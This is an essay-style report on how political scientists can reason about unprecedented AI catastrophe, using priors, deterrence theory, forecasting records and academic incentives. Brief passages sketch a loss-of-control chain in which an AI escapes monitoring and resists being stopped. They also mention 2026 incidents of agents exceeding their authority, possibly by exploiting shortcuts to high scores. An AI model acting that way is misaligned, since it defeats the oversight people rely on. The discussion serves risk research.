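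Bayesian statisticians start from a prior, a description of what they believed before seeing the data, and then update it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that when an event has never been observed, the result depends heavily on the prior, even among priors designed to express ignorance. If the risk is constant and 80 years have passed without a catastrophe, a prior that treats every annual probability of catastrophe as equally likely gives a 55% chance of at least one in the next century. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 33%.

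Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever else one knows. In their example, 167 patients had received a new contrast agent for medical scans without a serious reaction, so the rule of three put the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. An older agent caused such reactions in about 0.15% of patients. Assuming that the new agent was probably similar lowered the upper limit to 0.11%. When there are no events to count, the estimate depends mostly on background knowledge and analogy, and people who refuse to use them still have to pick a prior.

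The calculation is even less informative for AI. Computers in 1990 could not have taken over the world, so it makes no sense to assume a constant yearly risk. The relevant record covers only the years in which AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe have existed. If no such systems have existed yet, n is zero and the data are compatible with any level of risk. "It has never happened" is therefore a weaker argument for low risk from AI than from nuclear war, but the lack of data doesn't support high estimates either.

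Extinction poses a further difficulty, called observer selection, because it leaves nobody to record it. Suppose there are 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 3.7% risk of extinction every year. After 80 years, about 50 of them still have inhabitants, and historians on all 50 find no extinction in their records. If the yearly risk were 0.01%, about 992 planets would still have historians, and they would find the same thing.

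Philosophers disagree about what humanity's survival so far shows about the risk of extinction. Some conclude that survival is no evidence of safety, because only survivors can ask the question. Others compare the survivors to a prisoner who survives a firing squad and reasonably suspects that the marksmen meant to miss. The problem matters less for catastrophes that would leave many survivors. Smaller disasters and near misses also usually leave records, so researchers have a good reason to study them.

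### Nuclear deterrence as a precedent

Political scientists have a respected body of work on nuclear war, an event that has never happened. *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable* (Scoblic, 2023) repeats the historian Francis Gavin's three-number summary of the evidence: two bombs dropped, nine states with nuclear weapons and zero nuclear wars. In 1946, without waiting for more evidence, the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces would have to change from winning wars to averting them.

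The economist Thomas Schelling later gave the theory much of its structure. In *Texas National Security Review's Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin (2026)*, Gavin says Schelling faced a dilemma because nuclear weapons were immensely powerful, but using them would reflect a failure of strategy. Many people gave up on the problem, and others talked about abolishing the weapons. Schelling asked how two governments that both wanted to avoid a war could still end up in one.

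A simplified version of his reasoning about surprise attack shows how much theorists could work out without past cases. Suppose two rivals both prefer peace. A country that strikes first suffers a loss a from whatever retaliation the enemy can still manage. If it waits and the enemy strikes first, it suffers a larger loss b. Let q be the country's estimate of the chance that the enemy is about to strike. The expected loss is q × b from waiting and a from striking, so a country that only wants to limit its losses will strike when q is greater than a/b.

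If a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's missiles, a might be 20 and b might be 100, so a 20% suspicion of an attack is enough to start a war that neither side wants. If the enemy's missiles are safe in submarines, a might be 95, and striking first would make sense only if the country were almost certain of an attack. The model implies that a country can be safer when its enemy's weapons are harder to destroy.

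Theorists supported such models with analogies and near misses. Schelling compared the two sides to an armed householder and an armed burglar who would both rather the burglar left. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed how real governments behave when war looks close, though scholars' understanding of it is still changing 60 years later. Political scientists also had some practice in reasoning about what did not happen. Fearon (1991) argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that the discipline needs counterfactual claims, even if scholars often leave them implicit. One of his examples is Kenneth Waltz's claim that the United States and the Soviet Union would have dominated the world militarily even if nobody had split the atom.

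Deterrence theory gave governments usable advice about protecting their weapons from a first strike, and no nuclear war followed, but its record on other questions is mixed. *Just Like Yesterday (2023)* describes how later scholars extended the logic of deterrence into a theory of the nuclear revolution. They argued that nuclear-armed states could not win wars against each other, so they would have less reason to race for arms or to seek allies and strategic territory. But the superpowers kept building tens of thousands of warheads and competing for allies until the Cold War ended.

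The simple model of retaliation also does not explain why nuclear states did not use their weapons against enemies that could not retaliate. The Isegoria blog post *This taboo is an asset to be treasured* reproduces a 2008 passage in which Schelling counts five or six wars where one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. He writes that no one he had known could have imagined such a long period without nuclear use. If the main fact the theory is supposed to explain astonished one of its founders, that fact is weak evidence that the theory was right.

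In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow said that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (Schelling, 2005) reports that nobody seemed to find this extravagant. The arsenals grew, and the decade passed without a nuclear war. Snow's mistake is a reason to be cautious about arguing for a high probability of AI catastrophe from theory alone.

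Much of deterrence theory remains untestable. Scoblic points out that nobody knows how much of the peace to attribute to fear of retaliation and how much to luck. It is also unknown whether smaller nuclear weapons strengthen deterrence by making threats more credible or weaken it by making the weapons easier to use. Scoblic finds that experts still belong to the same few schools as during the Cold War, from those who want to prevail at every level of nuclear conflict to those who want to abolish the weapons. A RAND report from the late 1980s criticized the debate for tending "toward the theological". Johnson, who writes about counterfactual thinking and nuclear risk, attributes the split over deterrence partly to limited data, but also to ideology, vested interests and self-censorship. On the podcast *Horns of a Dilemma (2026)*, Gavin says that people often invoke "strategic stability", one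 of the field's basic terms, without defining it clearly.

The precedent shows that political scientists can accept a subject with almost no cases if it comes with clear models and questions a government wants answered. It doesn't show that they will agree about it. By the time Schelling wrote, governments had tested many nuclear weapons and knew what a bomb would do to a city, so only the war was hypothetical. But for the most extreme AI risks, what the technology could do is also in dispute.

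### What risk analysis adds

Engineers, insurers and public agencies have long had methods for making decisions about disasters they have never seen. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose applying these methods to AI. An analyst places each risk on a grid according to how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Sætra and Danaher tentatively put runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination by AI systems at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, treat it with safeguards, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. The response should be proportionate and take account of all the risks together.

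This approach lets people recognise a risk without committing to drastic action. A company could accept that AI might cause extinction and decide to tolerate the risk for now. However, the dispute is about where runaway AI belongs on the grid, and using the grid does not settle that. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that their placements are hypothetical and that existential risks are hard to fit into traditional risk management. They also expect some critics to refuse the exercise on the grounds that choosing which risks to measure is political.

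Engineers can estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened by breaking it into steps and estimating the probability of each one. If an aircraft has three hydraulic pumps, each pump fails on one flight in 1,000, and the failures are independent, all three should fail together on about one flight in a billion. But if a single burst pipe can disable all three, the real risk could be thousands of times higher.

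An analyst could treat loss of control over AI in the same way. A system might acquire a dangerous capability, act against its instructions, escape monitoring and then resist every attempt to stop it. Researchers can test some of these steps now, so the method replaces one unanswerable question with several smaller ones, some of which can be answered. But the assumption that the steps are independent is particularly bad here, because a system capable enough to escape monitoring would probably also be better at resisting attempts to stop it.

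### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI developers reported incidents in which AI agents acted beyond what people had authorised. Such behaviour had previously existed mainly in theory and laboratory tests, so these incidents, though small, weaken the claim that there is nothing to observe.

Incidents involving AI agents are good evidence that the behaviour in question can happen in practice. Investigators can find out what the agents were trying to do, how long people took to notice and which safeguards failed. For some questions, researchers can even meet the standard of causal identification. They can run the same task hundreds of times, add a safeguard in a random half of the runs, and compare the two halves to estimate how much the safeguard helps. Political scientists could study how companies and governments responded, including how much they told the public and who had the authority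 to stop the work.

The incidents are much weaker evidence of how often such things happen. Outsiders rarely know how many tasks agents completed without trouble, and developers may not notice or disclose every incident. The fact that an agent exceeded its authority also does not show that it wanted power. It might have done so because its instructions were ambiguous, because someone configured a test badly, or because it found a shortcut to a high score. These causes have different implications for more capable systems.

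Above all, the incidents cannot establish what would happen on a much larger scale. If people had contained all of ten incidents, the chance that the next one escapes containment could still be as high as 26%, by the same method as before. With 1,000 contained incidents, the upper limit would fall to 0.3%, but only if the agents in future incidents were no better at evading control than those in past ones. Developers are trying to make agents more capable, so applying that limit to future agents is the kind of extrapolation that King and Zeng warn about.

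A sceptic can fairly say that people stopped the agents each time and learned from it. Someone more worried can answer that contained incidents would probably precede a catastrophe, and that these incidents would look much the same whether or not a catastrophe was coming. To decide between these views, researchers would need to know whether safeguards are improving faster than the agents' ability to get around them. A list of incidents cannot provide evidence on that, but a series of comparable tests over several years could.

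### Who has to prove what

Much of the disagreement is about what people should do before the evidence is available. Many scholars think that anyone who claims an extraordinary danger must first produce evidence for it. People can imagine an unlimited number of disasters, each with some theory behind it, but money and attention for research are limited, which strengthens these scholars' case.

Another reason is that companies and defence contractors can profit from exaggerating what AI will do, as the international-security scholar Jon Lindsay writes in his essay for Perry World House. Stories of AI paradise and AI apocalypse both help to sell products and policies. Lindsay also finds that precise-looking extrapolations of AI progress contain dubious assumptions.

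Lindsay asks for evidence, but he also puts the chance that AGI will appear by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in all areas of thought. This is a strong prediction about an event that has never happened, and the lack of past cases supports it no better than it supports a high estimate. His argument for it is that AI systems cannot make meaningful commitments to a social world, so judgement will remain a human function. Someone who disagrees can dispute that claim without first settling who has the burden of proof.

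People on the other side multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would do, so a 1% chance of killing eight billion people counts as 80 million expected deaths. They see no sense in waiting for proof, since it would come only with the catastrophe itself. Price makes the same point with the emergency room comparison.

The weak point of this reasoning is the 1%. If it comes only from an abstract argument, a sceptic may think it is meaningless, and that a large enough imaginary harm could justify almost any policy. Some people go further and claim that nobody can give a meaningful probability for an unprecedented event, so the answer is always 50/50. Wiblin replies, in *Wiblin, Probability, and Nuclear War*, that the fastest way to show such people are wrong is to ask them several probability questions at once. For example, if the chance of a first nuclear war is 50% this year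 and also 50% this century, then there is no chance that it will come in any of the other 99 years. Showing that some numbers are absurd does not show that 1% is right, however, and the [record of experts at forecasting such events] is poor enough to make anyone cautious about a precise figure.

Both sides tend to think of their own position as the conservative one. Winkler and colleagues describe a case that shows how this can happen. A newborn girl was the first to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. A cautious analyst might assume the highest plausible rate of false alarms, which would put the chance that she was ill at 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues used everything they knew about the test and got 5.3%. The cautious assumption about the test gave a lower estimate of the child's risk, and so was less cautious about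 her health. In the same way, a referee's caution about accepting claims can conflict with an official's caution about risking lives.

It seems more sensible to let the burden of proof depend on what someone is asking for. A scholar who claims that AI will probably kill everyone should need very strong evidence to publish it as a finding. A government considering a halt to AI development should want good evidence too, because a halt would have serious downsides. A dissertation on how rival states could verify such a halt takes a few years of one person's work and makes no claim about how likely a catastrophe is. The lack of past cases is therefore a poor reason to reject the dissertation, even though it is a good reason to reject many conclusions about long-term AI risk.

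Sceptics can reply that researchers shouldn't spend even a few years on a question that research can't answer, and some questions about superhuman AI are like that. But research can answer whether inspectors can detect a large training run, and whether officials in a simulated crisis ignore warnings about an AI system. Either study could produce a result that its author did not expect.

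## What the record of political and AI forecasting shows

Communist governments fell across Central and Eastern Europe in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up two years later. Scholars of international relations had studied the Cold War for four decades, but very few expected it to end so soon or so peacefully. The failure embarrassed the discipline and gave political scientists good reason to be wary of anyone who claims to know what will happen decades from now.

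### The Soviet collapse

In 1992, the historian John Lewis Gaddis argued that international relations theorists had wanted a science of politics that could forecast world events, yet none of the three broad approaches they had developed since 1945 came close to anticipating how the Cold War would end. According to *Understanding the End of the Cold War*, from International Affairs at LSE, Gaddis thought theorists had kept looking for deterministic laws while natural scientists were learning to accept unpredictability. Another historian, Robert Conquest, advised students to "switch from political science to history".

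Dobson and Marsh ask why anyone should believe theorists' explanations of the end of the Cold War when theorists could not predict it. The two most common explanations, a carefully planned American victory and decay inside the Soviet system, are hard to reconcile.

Other scholars thought the main problem lay outside the theories. Ted Hopf replied to Gaddis that the sociology of the discipline had kept scholars from asking the right questions. In *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?*, Michael Cox looks at how Western specialists had studied the Soviet Union, which suggests that poor information was to blame.

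If Cox is right, political scientists should get better at anticipating AI's effects as they learn more about it, but if Gaddis is right, learning more may not help much. Hopf's explanation is the most uncomfortable. It implies that a discipline can overlook a huge change simply because nobody's career depends on asking about it.

The failure to foresee the Soviet collapse is also a problem for people who are confident that nothing drastic will happen, because the experts who missed it were in effect predicting that the Soviet Union would survive. CESRAN's *Understanding the End of the Cold War* points out that a few scholars came close to predicting how the Cold War would end. But when many people make many predictions, some will be right by luck, so a few successes are weak evidence that anyone had a reliable method.

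### Whether a good theory has to predict

People can understand why something happens without being able to say when it will happen next. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) give the example of earthquakes in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*. Geologists understand earthquakes fairly well but cannot predict when and where they will happen. Revolutions are similar. Intelligence analysts had known for years that Tunisia and Egypt were ripe for unrest, but the revolts of 2011 began with the suicidal protest of one Tunisian fruit seller. After that, each Egyptian's decision to join a protest depended on how many others seemed likely to join.

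Some theories imply that the events they explain will be unpredictable. The economist John Cochrane, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, uses the example of a bank run. If depositors knew that a run would start tomorrow, they would withdraw their money today, so the run would start today.

Cochrane distinguishes unconditional forecasts, such as whether unemployment will fall next quarter, from conditional ones, such as how much less people will work if the government raises their taxes. He thinks economists are bad at the first kind and fairly good at the second, at least at predicting the direction of the effect. He thinks people have an even worse record of predicting cause and effect in politics.

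Many political questions about long-term AI risk are conditional, such as whether rival states would cheat on an agreement to halt AI training. Nobody can check the answer until the states sign such an agreement.

Some political scientists think theories should have to make predictions. In 1996 James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett defended prediction in *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies*, partly because scholars can adjust an explanation to fit an outcome they already know, but not a prediction made beforehand. They pointed to a conditional forecast from research on the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely fight each other.

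Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that experts predict badly because expertise consists of knowing facts, and knowing facts is not enough to work out which inferences to draw. In *Judging Judgment*, he says that certain forecasting models have beaten both experts and rival models in hundreds of real-time forecasts in peer-reviewed publications. He is assessing research he has contributed to, but others can easily check published forecasts. Game theory models are most useful when the analyst can identify the players and what they want. That is often possible for governments and AI companies, but much harder for AI systems that nobody has built yet.

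Dismissing arguments about loss of control because they give no date would be unfair, since much of political science gives no dates either. But someone who says AGI will arrive by 2030 has made an unconditional forecast and should expect others to score it.

### Tetlock's study of experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years measuring how well experts predict political and economic events, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, while a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and Gardner, gives 82,361 predictions. Experts usually had to rate three possible outcomes for each question, so the larger number probably includes each rating separately.

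The participants were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and Tetlock promised them anonymity. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. An expert might estimate the probabilities that a country's GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to things that happen and low probabilities to things that don't. A forecaster who gives every event the average frequency for events of its kind can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which of those events will happen.

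The Brier score combines the two. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 90%:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gives all three possible outcomes the same probability. Events that experts had called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about 27% of the events they had called sure things did not happen. A simple rule that predicted more of the same beat the average expert, and statistical models did better still. Experts did no better in their own specialities than outside them.

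How the forecasters thought did make a difference. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, from foxes, who combine many small ideas and change their minds more readily. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Foxes were more accurate, though not by a wide margin.

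People often overstate the study's findings by citing it as proof that expert opinion is worthless. The experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. The experts were also answering a survey, with no prize for accuracy and no public embarrassment for mistakes. The economist Bryan Caplan has complained, as Collins reports, that the survey left out easy questions on which experts would have looked good.

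One of Tetlock's exercises is especially relevant to AI, because writers on AI like detailed scenarios. He asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, then split the possible futures into many narrower ones involving elections, a referendum and economic trouble. The probabilities experts gave these futures should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and for foxes it was 2.09. Describing a future in detail apparently makes it seem more likely. This is a good reason to distrust the probability someone gives to a vivid story about an AI takeover, and the same caution should apply to detailed stories in which everything goes well.

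### Ten and 25 years ahead

Tetlock found that forecasts were less accurate for more distant events, and that the rate of decline varied with the region, the period and the subject. But most of his questions concerned events no more than five years away, so the main study cannot show how accurate experts are over several decades.

He also ran a small side study with questions about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, the last of which became answerable in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, report the results. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, along with 40 about secession and changes to borders. These are the average Brier scores:

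| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

All the forecasters were less accurate the further ahead they predicted, but even at 25 years their forecasts were better than assuming no change. The nuclear specialists did best. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% in cases where a country became an openly nuclear power and 9% in cases where it did not, compared with 52% and 13% for other forecasters. Specialists on borders had no such advantage.

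The scores come from very few people, including four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. Some long-range forecasting is possible, but the evidence comes from subjects much more predictable than a new technology.

Better evidence is hard to find, because most old forecasts are too vague to score or depend on data that nobody collected. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* discusses these problems and gives some examples that can be checked. A forecast from 1980, for instance, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, quite close to the real figure of about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

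### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From 2011, the research agency of the US intelligence community ran a forecasting tournament among five research teams. In the first two years it asked them more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock's team won, partly by picking the most accurate 2% of its volunteers each year and grouping them together. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate in later years, so luck alone does not explain their results.

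*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts gave probabilities for events related to AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

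The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed about the risks could persuade each other, and mostly they could not. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and the two groups' views converged very little despite structured debate. An eightfold gap between well-informed people who had argued for months, with rewards for being persuasive, suggests that they disagree about something more basic than the facts each side knew.

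The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed even more sharply. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap does not measure how divided experts are in general. The participants tried to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. If two people can agree on such a question, they can find out within a few years which of them should revise their forecast.

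*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range estimates resemble an opinion poll more than predictions, because so many uncertain events lie between now and 2100. That seems like the right way to use them. They are good evidence of what thoughtful people believe, but much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

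By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
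|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The timing makes their mistakes more understandable, but forecasts are meant to anticipate events.

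The four outcomes are limited evidence that the experts deserve more trust about AI in general, because all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models and so are closer to one surprise than four. The experts also did worse than superforecasters on some questions about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. In all these cases the experts expected more change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

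Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than relying on individual forecasters, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

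### When forecasters now expect AGI

The estimates from 2022 are out of date, and more recent ones depend heavily on what people mean by AGI. The tournament's participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. This will be easy to check, though the answer will depend on Bostrom's judgement. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

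The institute surveyed a newer panel in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey counted a system as AGI only if it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming one arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

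Half of each group therefore expects AGI after about mid-century, though possibly before 2100. But a system could fall well short of this definition and still be dangerous. For example, an AI that was better than anyone at breaking into computers but mediocre at teaching history would not count as AGI.

These medians also suggest that the dispute over extinction is about more than timing. The experts and superforecasters of 2026 differed by only three years on when AGI would arrive, although they were not the same people who disagreed so much about extinction in 2022. People who expect the same system in the same year can still disagree about whether anyone could control it.

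### What short-range accuracy says about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The data therefore give no support for trusting the people who best predict the next few years about the rest of the century, as researchers would ideally do.

Part of the trouble is that scoring barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare disasters. Nobody would be left to score forecasts of human extinction if it happened, and if humanity survives, the scores will be almost the same. A forecaster who gave extinction by 2100 a 3% chance would get a Brier score of 0.0009, and one who gave it 0.38% would get about 0.00001. Their scores on a few ordinary questions about oil prices would outweigh that difference.

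In the long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues, nuclear specialists in 1997 gave a 5% chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years, while other participants gave 13%. No such use occurred, so the specialists got better scores. If a nuclear war had broken out in those ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against 0.73 for the others, and would now look complacent. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40% and 42%, so trusting the specialists more would barely change a reader's estimate.

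Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for questions like these because it heavily penalizes forecasters who give a tiny probability to something that then happens. This would give forecasters a stronger reason to take catastrophes seriously, but their forecasts still can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

Track records still have some value. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, ignoring them completely would mean being certain that the future has nothing in common with the past. Someone who has repeatedly underestimated AI progress should probably raise their forecasts of AI progress. How much they should raise their estimate of extinction risk depends on how they think capability leads to catastrophe, and no forecasting question has yet tested that view.

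### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, once held a research post in Oxford that required him to spend half his time on longtermism, and he became one of its best-known critics. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said that he does not think existential risk is very high and that the most speculative claims about it lack the kind of evidence he admired in the movement's earlier work on global health.

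One of the claims he criticizes is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and that, if people get through it, the risk will fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low. Much of the longtermist case depends on this. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity survives four more full centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk raises the average only to five, because the survivors still face a 20% risk in every later century. But if the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each century afterward, removing this century's risk raises the average from 800 centuries to 1,000.

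The enormous benefits that longtermists describe therefore depend on a forecast about risk many centuries from now. Thorstad has good reason to ask what evidence could support such a forecast, because accuracy in Tetlock's data fell quickly as the forecast horizon grew from 5 to 25 years.

The best reply is that people can fear an AI catastrophe in their own lifetimes without accepting longtermism or the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad notes that some people now argue this way. His objection to the hypothesis doesn't affect their argument, although he would still want evidence that the danger is real.

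Thorstad also holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. People who worry about AI can answer that forecasters are poor judges of what is extraordinary. In 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it achieved one less than three years later. This is a fair point about how fast AI systems might improve, but Thorstad can accept it and still ask for evidence that systems good enough to win mathematics medals would escape human control, or that people could not stop them if they did.

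## How careers, journals and funding shape what gets studied

Hopf argued that scholars failed to foresee the end of the Cold War because their discipline discouraged the right questions. The same may be true of long-term AI risk. To get jobs, scholars need publications that older colleagues value. If those colleagues give little credit to work on AI catastrophe, ambitious scholars will write about something else, even if they privately think the danger is serious.

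### What people inside universities report

In 2017 Heather Roff, a scholar known for her work on lethal autonomous weapons, wrote a farewell post for Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. She was leaving academia for a leading AI company. She complained that political scientists treat advising governments and international organisations as beneath them, and that they congratulate scholars for studying a diplomatic meeting but condemn them for taking part in it. She added that they say interdisciplinary work is great, "except when we need to hire or tenure it."

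Roff knew both academia and policy, since she had advised governments and taken part in United Nations talks on weapons. But she gives no example of a committee turning anyone down. She said she left because her position between scholarship and advocacy was uncomfortable and she was growing more interested in AI. People who are happy in their departments don't write farewell posts, so posts like hers will make a discipline look worse than it is. One colleague replied that the field was changing in the ways Roff wanted, though perhaps too gradually to keep people like her.

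She also expected to blog less freely once she left for a company. If political scientists who understand AI keep moving to the companies that build it, universities will lose their expertise and the public will lose some independent commentary.

A doctoral student in the first week of a political science programme at Georgetown University was more optimistic. In an online exchange about choosing a research topic, the student argued that some topics do far more good than others without harming career prospects. If every student accurately predicted what the job market would reward, the student reasoned, any topic that was both valuable and good for a career would already be crowded. But the student thought most people choose topics that interest them and that they are good at, which leaves some valuable topics uncrowded.

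Someone with a doctorate in economics replied that economics graduate students are extremely attuned to the job market, and that advisers eventually push the others in the same direction. This person suggested choosing topics that do hurt career prospects, because few people work on them. Professors had recommended several kinds of useful but poorly rewarded work, including replicating earlier studies and describing trends without proving their cause. The student later reported that economics and political science did seem to differ, for unclear reasons, and that replications earned reasonable credit in political science.

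Philosophers give an explanation closer to the economist's. In Justice Everywhere, Alexandru Volacu, a political theorist at the University of Bucharest, compares his colleagues to the drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. Universities reward academics for publishing as many articles as possible in good journals, and they can do that most efficiently by staying with a few narrow topics they already know. Volacu adds that political philosophers dislike uncertainty and design their thought experiments to remove it, a habit that would steer them away from AI risk even without career incentives.

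These accounts show how career pressure could work, but not how often it changes what anyone studies. Only Volacu connects the problem to extinction from AI, and he is writing about political philosophers. Roff's speciality was weapons, and the Georgetown student was thinking mainly about economic growth and democracy.

### Novel papers and slow recognition

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tested some of these complaints on a much larger sample in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, which covered 661,643 research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They looked for papers that cited pairs of journals no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs with little in common. For example, one paper identified what an epilepsy drug acts on by connecting psychiatric research with work on how genes switch on and off. Nine of the 861 possible pairs among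 the journals it cited were new, enough to put it in the top 1% of its field for novelty.

About 89% of papers made no new combination. Wang and colleagues called the top 1% in each field highly novel and counted citations for 15 years. The table compares the highly novel papers with papers that made no new combination, adjusting for field, number of authors, international co-authorship and length of reference list. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

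| Outcome after 15 years | Odds for highly novel papers |
|---|---|
| Among the 1% most cited papers | 57% higher |
| Among the 1% most cited by other fields | 95% higher |
| Among the 1% most cited within their own field | No clear difference |
| Among the 10% least cited, rather than the middle 80% | 15% higher |

If an ordinary paper had a 1% chance of becoming one of the most cited, a 57% increase in the odds would give a comparable highly novel paper a chance of only about 1.6%. Highly novel papers were also less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited in the first two years, and had a clear advantage only from the fourth year. Within their own field, they were behind for seven years.

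Slow recognition of novel work is a problem for assistant professors, who have about six years to win tenure. The outside experts who judge their cases usually come from their own field, where recognition is slowest. A highly novel paper published in the first year of the job could eventually become famous among computer scientists but still look unimpressive to political scientists when the department votes.

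Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of comparable papers. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in the current year, so it favours papers that catch on quickly. The result depends on statistical adjustments. In the raw averages, novel papers appeared in journals with higher impact factors. Wang and colleagues cannot say whether editors avoid novel papers, referees dislike them or authors send them elsewhere.

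For political science, the results about delay are more credible than those about risk. In the social sciences, the finding that citations to novel papers vary more widely did not hold in a separate test. In the arts and humanities, the early disadvantage and the lower impact factors did not hold either, which may matter for political theory. Wang and colleagues suspect that the database covers those fields poorly.

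Their measure would also miss much of the novelty in work on AI risk. It covers only pairs of established journals, so a political science paper that cited both the *American Political Science Review* and AI safety preprints would get no novelty score for that combination.

### Grants that cross disciplines

Interdisciplinary research is much more common than novel research in this sense. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 8% of cross-disciplinary journal pairs were new. A study of how states could verify a pause in AI training might combine computer science and international relations in a familiar way and still have trouble getting funding.

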